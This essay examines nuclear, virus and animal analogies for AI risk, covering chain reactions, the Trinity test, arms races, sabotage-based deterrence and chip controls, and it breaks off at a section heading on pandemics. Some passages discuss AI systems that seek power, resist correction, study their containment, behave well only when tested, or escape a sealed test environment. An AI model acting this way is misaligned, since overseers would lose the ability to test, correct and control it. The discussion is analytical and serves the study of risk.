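# Nuclear weapons, pandemics and power-grid failures as analogies for AI risk

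## What does it mean to reason about AI risk by analogy?

Reasoning about AI risk by analogy means using a familiar case, such as a nuclear weapon, a pandemic or a large blackout, to draw a conclusion about the harm that AI could do. The familiar case is the source of the analogy and AI is its target. People argue this way because no AI system has yet caused a disaster on the scale under debate, so nobody can calculate a rate from past cases. Analogical arguments are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, as Easwaran notes in his review of the philosopher Paul Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, and people typically use them in fields they do not yet understand well enough for anything better.

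"AI risk" is a loose term for harms with very different causes. Misuse is harm that people deliberately use AI to cause, as when a fraudster clones a voice or a terrorist group gets help with a pathogen. An accident is harm that nobody intended, as when a hospital's software recommends the wrong dose. Loss of control is harm by AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop. Each category includes many failure modes, which are distinct ways things can go wrong, each with its own causes. A scenario is a more specific story of how one failure mode plays out, with actors and a sequence of events.

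The source of an analogy seldom resembles AI in every respect. A reactor meltdown and a nuclear attack depend on the same physics, but the meltdown is an accident and the attack is deliberate. Saying that AI is "like nuclear" leaves it unclear which kind of risk is meant.

### How the comparisons became prominent

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a short preamble, the organisers explained that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. They hoped that a succinct statement would open up discussion, as DW reported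 in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

Read literally, the sentence compares the risks only in importance. Someone could sign it while believing that AI would cause harm in a way that no bomb or virus does. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, went further. He called for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the atomic bomb existed. He also said that the public was not thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risks of nuclear war and needed to put the same level of effort into AI. These claims about how institutions behave and what they can achieve need more support than a ranking of priorities does.

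Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023) catalogues 55 analogies and framings for AI, sorted by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for, or what side-effects it has. Maas uses nuclear weapons as the example of a "critical strategic asset", a framing that directs attention to races between states and to proliferation. Pandemics and power failures have no entries of their own. The closest entry to a power failure is the "complex adaptive system", which Maas links to critical thresholds and to "normal accidents", which arise from the ordinary working of a tightly connected system.

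Maas compiled the list because a framing can steer policy. *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, published in The Regulatory Review, contrasts a "black box", which outsiders cannot understand, with an "organism", whose development and function researchers can discover. To indicate how strong the effect of a framing is, Maas cites a 2011 experiment that described crime to some participants as a "beast" and to others as a "virus". The "beast" readers leaned more towards law and order, and the "virus" readers gave more weight to public-health-style measures, but a majority in both groups still favoured law and order.

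### The form of the argument

In an argument by analogy, the source has features A and B, the target has A, and we conclude that the target probably has B. The two cases need not look alike for this to work. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other.

The conclusion of an argument by analogy does not follow with certainty, and the argument's form does not show how strongly it follows. Counting shared features does not show this either. Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why with an example. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than Mars did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. If more shared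 features made a stronger argument, the Antarctic microbes would be stronger evidence for life on Mars today than for life there in the distant past. But cold works against life, so the extra shared feature weakens the argument.

The connection between A and B has to be right, a requirement the philosopher Mary Hesse set out in 1966. She pictured an analogy as a table with one column for the source and one for the target. The rows show similarities between the two cases, and the columns show how the features within each case are related. She required these relations within a case to be causal. A must help to bring about B in the source, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target. She also required that no essential property of the source be known to be missing from the target. For example, physicists once modelled heat on the flow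 of a fluid. By Hesse's standard, that analogy became unacceptable once they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

Bartha thinks Hesse is slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, noted that metal points attract the fluid, and guessed that they would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction to points, but the correlation was strong enough to make the guess reasonable, and he called for an experiment to test it. Nobody can settle a claim about an AI catastrophe by experiment, which is a reason to hold such claims closer to Hesse's standard than to Franklin's. Bartha's own account has two conditions. The first, which he calls the prior association, is a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the further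 feature that the argument carries over. The second, which he calls the potential for generalization, is that there is reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference preventing it.

A comparison by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith shows how the conditions apply. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) considers what would happen if AI systems that make plans, understand their own situation and outperform people at important tasks sought power in ways that nobody intended. Carlsmith observes that the harm from a bridge failure or plane crash is limited and contained, while an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory can spread fast and become harder to contain over time. He thinks the virus is a better analogue for such AI systems than the plane. The virus is the source, the power-seeking AI system is the target, and "harder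 to contain as time passes" is B.

The features of the two cases fall into three groups. The positive analogy is the set of features that the source and target share, the negative analogy is the set they do not share, and the neutral analogy is the set of source features that may or may not have a counterpart in the target.

| | Engineered virus | Power-seeking AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Can exist in many copies, any one of which can give rise to more | The same holds of software |
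| Negative analogy | Makes no plans and needs living hosts | Makes plans and needs computers and electricity |
| Neutral analogy | Copies itself without anyone's help, and becomes harder to contain with time | Unknown |

B is in the bottom row because it is the conclusion the argument is meant to infer. For a virus, A leads to B because every infected person can infect others, so the number of places where the virus has to be stopped keeps growing. For AI, Carlsmith describes a somewhat different link. A system that gains power can use it to gain more and to resist correction, and he mentions self-copying only as something it could "perhaps" do. The virus analogy therefore supports only the route to B through copying, and only to the extent that copies can find computers to run on whose owners do not switch them off. The route through accumulated power has no counterpart in a virus, so it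 needs a separate argument, which makes up most of Carlsmith's text.

### Four uses, and how much similarity each needs

Whether the virus comparison is good enough depends on what it is used for. In the 1780s the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think them inhabited. The logician Susan Stebbing later found this argument suggestive because Reid claimed so little. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets. Stebbing and Mill were judging different claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the claim that an idea deserves to be taken seriously from the claim that it has a certain degree of probability, and Bartha warns that one does not translate easily into the other.

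An analogy needs the least similarity when it only has to show that something is possible. For example, an engineered virus that could kill nearly everyone is a counterexample to the claim that engineers always make a technology safe eventually by learning from its failures, because the first failure might leave nobody to learn from it. Carlsmith grants that most current technologies went through many errors on the way, but the virus still refutes the general rule, and it doesn't have to resemble AI to do so. Arguing that AI might be a second exception requires only that AI, the target, has feature A and that there is no known obstacle to the link.

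Estimating how likely something is takes much more evidence than a single case can provide. One virus's escape shows that escapes are possible, but not how often they happen. Estimating a rate requires a reference class, a set of past cases that includes the laboratories from which nothing escaped. These cases must also resemble AI in whatever affects the frequency, such as how many organisations do the work, how much care they take and how many times they run the risk. A shared mechanism is not enough, because two hazards can work in the same way and still differ a thousandfold in how often they occur.

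People also use analogies as policy templates, arguing that what worked in one field should be done in another. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a simple example: AI might do more harm than good, as cigarettes do, and governments regulate cigarettes, so they should regulate AI. The shared harmfulness is a reason to want some regulation, but not to expect the same regulation to work. Cigarette regulation depends on packets that shops sell and states can tax. For a policy to serve as a template, the two cases must share the conditions that made it succeed, and how dangerous they are matters little. The same requirement applies to larger proposals. Maas points out that when people propose a body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, or on CERN, the European physics laboratory, they tacitly adopt a view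 of which problems need global governance and whether such a body is feasible.

The remaining use of analogy is to warn about what will not work. Carlsmith calls the human record of safety and security in the highest-stakes settings, including laboratories for the most dangerous pathogens, nuclear power plants and weapons facilities, "very far from comforting". For this warning to apply to AI, the organisations need to be similar. If tired staff and managers under pressure caused the lapses, the difference between a virus and a computer matters little, provided that the organisations handling them both work under those conditions.

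A difference between the source and target of an analogy can even strengthen a warning. Unlike a virus, the AI systems that Carlsmith has in mind might study the procedures meant to contain them, and might behave well during a test because it is a test. If people have trouble containing something that makes no plans, they need a special reason to expect less trouble with something that does. Possible reasons are that developers can run the same AI system through a test thousands of times and examine its inner workings, while nobody can rerun an outbreak. The warning therefore doesn't settle whether existing safeguards are enough, but it shifts the burden of proof to those who say they are.

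### Are the analogies chosen for the picture they evoke?

Matthew Barnett's essay *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2024, collects ten comparisons from well-known participants in the debate, including Carlsmith's virus and Hinton's remark that AI is like nuclear weapons. Barnett complains that people choose such comparisons for the image they evoke, and that audiences then mistake the image for evidence. His main example is a comparison passed on by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, with people who raise a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming while it is small, but when it is grown it could tear off its keepers' faces, however well they treat it.

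Barnett accepts that the chimpanzee analogy proves it is logically possible for a creature to seem friendly and turn out otherwise, but he sees no reason to prefer it to a golden retriever as a guide to what AI will probably be like. The chimpanzee is the more frightening image, but he does not count that as a reason. He adds that people who worry about AI are quick to find the flaws in reassuring comparisons, such as "it's like Google Maps". He accepts analogies as explanations, and as evidence when someone has searched for all the relevant cases without favouring those that suit the conclusion.

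Chris Leong defended the chimpanzee analogy in the comments. He wrote that many people assume developers can produce a moral AI by treating it as good parents treat a child, and that the analogy is a useful reminder that appearances can deceive. Barnett replied that he saw no strong reason to think they do in this case.

The dispute is easier to resolve if we ask what links A to B. A chimpanzee that people rear from infancy may still attack them, because rearing leaves its inherited temperament largely unchanged. A golden retriever descends from many generations of dogs that people bred for gentleness. Which animal is the better analogy depends on whether training shapes what an AI system is disposed to do, as breeding does with dogs, or only how it behaves under supervision. Barnett expects people to evaluate, inspect and select AI systems, which supports the retriever analogy. Carlsmith's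 point about tests supports the chimpanzee analogy, since selecting for good behaviour in a test may favour systems that can detect when they are being tested. Answering the question requires evidence from AI systems themselves.

Barnett advised replacing analogies with detailed arguments about AI itself. He expected AI systems to develop within human society, share its concepts and come under increasing regulation, and he called this a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends in 2024". David Manheim objected in a comment on the post the next day. He wrote that the systems in question do not exist yet, so Barnett has no theory of them to offer in place of the analogies. The word "straightforward" itself relies on the image of a line continuing in its current direction, and it is not obvious that this is easier to justify than a comparison with other kinds of minds. Manheim called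 Barnett's approach "reasoning by analogy with extra steps", and thought that readers can at least see what the argument is when an analogy is made openly.

Barnett had labelled his sketch a picture and not an argument, which weakens the reply somewhat, but Manheim is still right about its structure. The source is the chatbot of 2024, A is its training on human writing and its adjustment to what customers want, and B is that it mostly does what people ask. The two sides dispute whether A will still produce B in systems far more capable than their makers, and calling the extrapolation "straightforward" ignores that dispute. The chimpanzee is no better as evidence than Barnett thought, but anyone extrapolating from current chatbots also has to state and defend the link between A and B.

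## What does the comparison with nuclear technology support?

Some people who compare AI to nuclear weapons are thinking of the chain reaction inside a bomb, and others of the first atomic test, the project that built the bomb, or the threats and treaties that followed. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials draw lessons for artificial superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field) both from the Manhattan Project and from the few years when only the United States had the bomb. One of these comparisons can fail while another holds. For example, someone may think that AI progress could feed on itself as a chain reaction does, and still doubt that inspectors could track computer chips as they track uranium.

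### Chain reactions and self-improving AI

A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron can split and release two or three new neutrons. Some of these leak out of the material or end up in nuclei that do not split, and the others cause new fissions. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If there are N₀ neutrons at the start, then the number after n generations is

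N = N₀ × kⁿ

Small differences in k matter greatly over many generations. A population of 1,000 neutrons falls to about 5 after 50 generations if k = 0.9, because 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005. It grows to about 117,000 if k = 1.1, because 1.1⁵⁰ is about 117.

Alan Turing applied this idea to minds in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He compared an idea that enters a mind with a neutron that enters an atomic pile, the early name for a reactor. In a small pile the disturbance dies away, but in a large enough pile it grows until the pile is destroyed. Turing thought that most human minds are "sub-critical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces less than one idea in reply, and he asked whether a machine could be super-critical. He was writing about ideas, not machines that redesign themselves. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every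 intellectual activity could design still better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, combined Turing's comparison with Good's argument by likening k to the average number of further improvements that each self-improvement triggers. He pointed out that the first reactor, in December 1942, ran at a k of only 1.0006, and that the reaction would have died out if k had been slightly below 1.

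People conclude that AI progress will escape its developers' control once AI systems do enough of the research that improves them. This follows only if each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size; it isn't enough that AI systems help to build their successors. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, a column of September 2026, writes that the industry has entered a phase of "recursive self-improvement" and pictures matches in a room full of gasoline that build new matches. But if each match builds fewer than one new match on average, the matches run out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, September 2026) finds that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, which in Turing's terms means that the pile is still sub-critical.

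That finding offers only limited reassurance, because a sub-critical pile still multiplies whatever people put into it. If each improvement leads to 0.9 further ones (k = 0.9), those lead to 0.81 more, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 improvements for every one that people supply, counting the original. At k = 0.99 the total is 100. Progress could therefore speed up a great deal before it becomes self-sustaining, so acceleration alone doesn't show that k has passed 1.

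The comparison is weaker in assuming that k stays constant. Uranium nuclei are all alike, so the fiftieth generation of fissions is about as easy to cause as the first, at least until the material heats up and expands. Researchers, by contrast, tend to find the easy improvements first. Bloom et al. (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. This would push k down as AI improves, while automation would push it up. A pile becomes critical as it gets bigger because a smaller share of the neutrons escapes through its surface. In AI research, the escaping neutrons correspond roughly to gains that are wasted while the work waits for human decisions, new chips or slow experiments, and this loss shrinks as AI systems take over more of these steps. The comparison with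 uranium can't show which effect is larger.

The comparison with a chain reaction also suggests rapid growth, which the formula does not imply. Growth continues or dies out depending on k, but the time available to react depends on how long each generation lasts. A generation in a bomb takes about ten billionths of a second, so 50 generations take less than a millionth of a second. If a round of AI improvement took a month, 50 rounds would take more than four years. Reactors can run with k very close to 1 because slightly less than 1 per cent of the neutrons emerge seconds late, which slows the growth enough for operators to move the control rods. Even if AI could have a threshold like the one in a reactor, estimating how fast it would improve beyond that threshold would require separate evidence.

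### The test that nobody could undo

In July 1942, at a meeting of physicists in Berkeley, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this could not happen, and the first nuclear test, Trinity, went ahead on 16 July 1945.

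The best-known written calculation, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, a year after the test. It compares the energy fusion would add with the energy the hot air would radiate away, and deliberately assumes that nitrogen fuses much more readily than seemed plausible. Even with that assumption, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest, a factor of about 1.6, at temperatures that no bomb then under consideration could reach, and the three physicists expected a further kind of energy loss to widen it there. They still called for more work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

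A later calculation was badly wrong. On 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They had expected the lithium-6 in the fuel to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and had assumed that the lithium-7 would be inert. In the explosion, high-energy neutrons also broke up the lithium-7, which produced extra tritium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

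The philosopher Toby Ord compares the two cases in *The Precipice* (2020). Of two major calculations about thermonuclear reactions, the physicists got one right and one wrong. Ord thinks a record like this is not reliable enough to risk humanity's future on, though he doesn't conclude that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was 50 per cent. Two cases are a very small sample, and the calculations were of somewhat different kinds. Castle Bravo's predicted yield was a best estimate, which can err in either direction, while the ignition report tried to set an upper limit by making pessimistic assumptions. Still, the Castle Bravo designers went wrong by leaving out a reaction, which more careful arithmetic would not have caught, and such an omission can make an upper limit wrong too.

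Ord had worked out the general point with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

When a calculated risk is tiny, most of the real risk comes from the possibility that the calculation is wrong. An example with invented numbers shows why. An argument puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but one in a thousand arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, and when there is a flaw, the chance of catastrophe is one in a hundred. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the figure in the argument.

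People use the story of the ignition report to warn that AI developers should not rely on a safety argument alone before taking an irreversible step. The warning applies to AI only if the step really is irreversible and the safety argument is the kind that can leave something out.

AI clearly meets the second condition. The physicists at least knew from theory which gains and losses to compare, and nobody has an equivalent theory for how an advanced AI system will behave. As with Carlsmith's virus, this difference between the two cases strengthens the warning. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, describes a small example of the problem from July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment that was supposed to be sealed.

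AI less clearly meets the first condition. Trinity was a single event at a known time, and the physicists could not stop it once it had begun. Developers usually train an AI system over weeks or months, test it along the way and release it in stages, and they can withdraw it if problems appear. A step becomes irreversible only if the system can keep people from withdrawing it, or if somebody publishes a copy that others can download. So the comparison fits particular decisions, such as publishing a model, much better than it fits "building AI" as a whole. It also gives no estimate of how likely a global catastrophe is, since the atmosphere never ignited and the mistake at Bikini, though deadly, was not a catastrophe on that scale.

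### The crash project and the race

People in Washington now use the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, as a model for AI development. Gibbons notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI, and that in February 2025 the Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

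The comparison supports two inferences. The first is that a government can reach a difficult technical goal years earlier by concentrating money and talent on it. This worked in 1942 because the goal was clear and the atomic bomb had no commercial market, so only the state would have built one. With AI, there is no agreement on what would count as finishing, and private companies already pay for the work. A government might still speed up AI development by supplying electricity or pooling the companies' research, but the success of the bomb project in 1945 is weak evidence of how much.

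Even for nuclear weapons, the history only weakly supports the other inference, that the first state to build a technology wins a lasting advantage. The American monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949, and spies inside the project helped to shorten it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that Ord, in a later study published in 2022, draws on this history to reject a proposal to leave AI safety research until just before powerful AI arrives. The proposal assumes that the leading project will have a comfortable head start. Ord argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving very little time for the research.

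The race was also less close than the scientists had feared. Many of them joined the Manhattan Project because they believed that Germany was building a bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that the German programme was far behind, but the American one continued anyway. Because the project began with a mistaken belief about the rival, anyone who uses it to argue for a race today should explain how they know what the rival is doing.

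Gibbons objects to the nuclear framing on other grounds. The United States requires its nuclear weapons to be safe, secure and under positive control, a standard the Department of Defense calls "surety". The armed forces guard the weapons, and technical systems prevent unauthorised use. AI companies, by contrast, make money by distributing their systems as widely and quickly as they can. Gibbons argues that if these systems are as dangerous as some experts claim, they deserve the same surety, but she doubts that this is possible now that they have spread so far. She also compares the heads of AI companies with the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Both make decisions that could harm millions of people, but the president must win an election and can be impeached by Congress, while company heads answer to investors. She thinks the government needs time and room to deal with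 these dangers.

Proposals for a new Manhattan Project tend to include the urgency of the original but omit government custody of the technology. This selectivity doesn't make them wrong. A supporter could reply that a government project would provide custody because the state would own the systems. That would hold only while the systems stayed inside the project, and a programme meant to win an economic race as well as a military one would be under pressure to release them.

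Whether racing makes sense depends on what the contestants stand to lose, which game theory helps to describe. Kluth discusses several games that Cold War strategists used. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, and the worst outcome is to cooperate while the other defects. If the same players meet repeatedly, however, they can settle into stable cooperation, which Kluth credits with keeping the Cold War from becoming a direct war. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the worst outcome is that neither swerves, so a driver who is certain that the other will not swerve does better to swerve. Kluth thinks Chicken fits AI better, because a crash could mean extinction and could happen by accident.

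Both games assume that the player who keeps going alone wins something. The first state to build the bomb did win something, because it could control the weapon. If a state built an AI system that it could not control, the system might be as dangerous to its makers as to their rival. Winning alone would then be worse than slowing down together, and the situation would resemble the Stag Hunt, a third game that Kluth mentions. In that game, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, and each settles for a rabbit only if he fears that the other will leave. The remedy is reassurance, such as a way to check that the rival has slowed down too. How far the race comparison holds therefore depends on how likely loss of control is, and the history of the bomb provides no evidence about that.

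Most scholars in Hatz's review avoid calling the whole competition an "arms race", because AI is a general-purpose technology with many uses besides military ones. Some have built models that fit AI more closely. Hatz reports that Stafford and colleagues (2022) combined the security dilemma of a nuclear race with features of a patent race. They found that spending on safety can increase the total risk if it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner, and that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. These results come from a model rather than observation, but they show what researchers can learn by adapting the nuclear comparison to AI.

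### Deterrence by sabotage

Deterrence between the superpowers rested on mutual assured destruction. Each side could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither had a reason to attack first. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang adapt this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain dominance through superintelligence, first with covert action and cyberattacks and, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres. If every state expects sabotage, none has much to gain from such an attempt.

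Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an unmistakable event, a nuclear explosion on its territory, whereas the AI version requires a state to act before a rival's project succeeds. It must find out about the project, judge how close it is to success and damage it badly enough that the rival can't resume the next month. Deterrence between the superpowers required none of these steps, because submarines with missiles could strike back no matter how well each side understood the other's laboratories.

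The nuclear precedent for striking a programme before it succeeds comes from non-proliferation, not deterrence. According to a September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which the news site Minval Politika published in Russian, Israeli air strikes helped end the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Syria, while India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan withstood outside pressure and got the bomb. This record suggests that sabotage sometimes works against weak states that can't retaliate effectively, but it offers little support for expecting a stable balance between the United States and China.

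The proposal also relies on a somewhat optimistic view of how the Cold War went. The *Foreign Affairs* essay describes how close the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came to nuclear war, and how a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships. A document from OpenAI on international security calls the early Cold War perhaps the closest historical analogue for AI, and acknowledges "harrowing close calls and a great degree of luck". If luck was a large part of why nuclear war didn't happen, then its absence is weaker evidence that deterrence is reliable, whether for nuclear weapons or for AI.

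Kluth adds an objection that applies to every version of deterrence. In the old metaphors, the players were people who wanted to survive, and the technology was a tool they used. An AI system that acts for itself would be another player, and it might not share the human instinct to avoid catastrophe. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction avoids part of this problem because it is aimed at governments, which can be deterred, but it offers no protection once such a system exists.

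### Chips, uranium and inspectors

A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. Training an advanced AI model requires large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can produce. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, regard this dependence on a finite physical input as the one fortunate similarity between the two technologies. They estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Several proposals build on the similarity, including one from Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, for a system like the Non-Proliferation Treaty in which only states with adequate domestic regulation could hold powerful chips.

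The inference from nuclear technology is that whoever controls the material controls the danger. This holds for bombs because every bomb contains its own fissile material. A state with enough plutonium for one bomb can't build a hundred, however good its scientists are. But a trained AI model doesn't contain the chips that trained it. It consists of weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone who has them can copy them almost for free. Running the model takes chips too, but far fewer than training it did. Control over chips can therefore limit who trains the most advanced models and how many copies someone can run at once, but it does little against a group that needs only a few copies of an existing model.

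Klyman and Piliero also write that once a developer releases a model openly, very little can prevent its spread, and others can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it a little further. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, finds that export controls on software and data have historically worked far worse than controls on physical goods. Sastry and colleagues (2024) favour governing AI through chips, but according to Hatz, they acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. They borrow the logic of controlling an input without claiming that chips and uranium are alike.

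Peaceful and military uses are also easier to tell apart for uranium than for AI. Klyman and Piliero point out that a power station can run without producing bomb-grade material, so a country that enriches uranium to that level reveals something about its intentions. But an AI system that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and the chips do the same calculations in both cases. The amount of fissile material needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little, whereas the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling as methods improve. A limit on chips that keeps a dangerous capability out of reach this year may therefore fail to do so later.

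It is unclear how much controlling materials did to limit the spread even of nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* notes that knowledge of how to build them spread quickly and that countries of modest means could do so if they were willing to pay the price, yet only nine countries have them today. The *Foreign Affairs* essay attributes much of the restraint to other causes. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under heavy American pressure, combined with promises of protection, while Sweden and Switzerland found the cost too high. If these causes mattered more than safeguards on material, copying the safeguards would leave out much of what worked. The United States could not pressure China over AI by threatening to withdraw protection, and cost is less of a deterrent when a technology earns money.

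The best-known institutional proposal is an "IAEA for AI". The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called for a comparable body for AI. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Horowitz and Kahn note that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind held up the agency as an example, but they reject the framework. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, so a nuclear model raises false expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. Other objections in the works Hatz reviews are that the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules, that software is hard to monitor, that private companies lead the field, and that governments do not agree about AI's risks as they did about nuclear risks after Hiroshima.

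The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology is persuasive against a single agency for all of AI, which would have to supervise both hospital software and military drones. It is less persuasive against a body that inspects only the largest data centres. Baker (2023), whom Hatz discusses, studied how inspectors verified nuclear arms agreements and concluded that verification for AI might become manageable if it concentrated on chips and if governments developed the methods in advance. Inspectors could check how many chips a company has and perhaps how it uses them, but they could not find copies of a model on other people's computers. The proposal is therefore plausible for one purpose, making sure that no one secretly trains a very large model.

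Critics of the nuclear template propose alternatives. Klyman and Piliero would restrict behaviour instead of possession. They cite the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated how ships and aircraft behaved near each other but let both sides keep their navies. They suggest that states could similarly notify each other of dangerous AI incidents or large training runs. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is more urgent and should come before attempts at international frameworks.

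### Do the differences spoil the comparison?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and sorted them by the problem they address: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and safety regulation within a country. She argues that the differences between AI and nuclear technology often do not undermine the comparison. Critics usually say the two are too different for lessons to carry over, but Hatz replies that this objection applies to copying a policy, while scholars mostly use the comparison for other purposes. It provides concepts such as deterrence and stability, which remain useful even when conditions differ, and warnings about what will not work. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once considered similar ones, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946 to place atomic energy under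 international control.

Her defence is most convincing for warnings, such as Ord's lesson about secrecy. Spies got secrets out of a guarded laboratory in the desert, so it is hard to expect better security from companies whose staff change jobs often and whose work is spread across many offices. But a warning needs a causal link that exists in both cases. The leaks at Los Alamos had to do with many people knowing the secrets and a rival badly wanting them, and both conditions hold for AI. A warning based on the radioactivity of plutonium would not carry over to AI.

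Borrowed concepts need more care than Hatz's account suggests. She cites Mutual Assured AI Malfunction as a nuclear concept that adapts well to new conditions. It helps to state the question of whether rivals could stop each other. But most people believe that "mutual assured destruction" was stable, and a reader can easily assume from the similar name that the AI version would be too, even though the nuclear stability depended on weapons that could survive a first strike. Scholars can guard against this by listing the conditions that made the concept apply to nuclear weapons and checking whether each one holds for AI. Hatz describes work of this kind by Ding (2024) on how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with its rivals. Ding found that sharing more complex technology requires more trust, because each side risks exposing secrets when it explains how the technology works.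 Proposals to share AI safety techniques with China, on the model of the electronic locks on nuclear weapons, have to meet that condition.

The number of works in the review is also not evidence that the analogy is sound. Hatz included only works that use a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations about AI, so work by people who found the comparison useless would rarely be among the 43. She reports that the scholars acknowledge another limit, that the nuclear age happened only once. Nobody can rerun it without the Cold War to see which of its policies made the difference.

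### Which scenarios the comparisons bring to mind

Each comparison draws attention to some AI scenarios and away from others. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security studies centre at Stanford University, argues that AI today is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war, and that equating it with the sudden effects of an attack encourages all-or-nothing thinking. Nuclear winter is the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, and most of its victims would die from failed harvests, later and far from the attack. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) makes a related complaint about a more literal link between the two technologies. It argues that researchers and policymakers worry so much about AI launching nuclear weapons that they neglect more realistic threats. The right-hand column below gives examples of scenarios that someone relying on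 one comparison alone could overlook.

| Comparison | AI scenario it brings to mind | AI scenario that is easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction | An AI system improves itself faster and faster until people can no longer correct it | A system that does not improve itself at all gives the same wrong medical advice in thousands of hospitals |
| The test that nobody could undo | Developers switch on a new system and lose control of it at once | A system passes its tests, and the harm appears after months of ordinary use |
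| Crash project and race | A rival state builds superintelligence first and uses it to dominate | The winner of the race cannot control what it has built |
| Deterrence and control of materials | A government secretly trains a very powerful model, and its rivals bomb the data centre | A small group downloads an existing model, removes its safeguards and uses it for cyberattacks |

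## What does the comparison with pandemics support?

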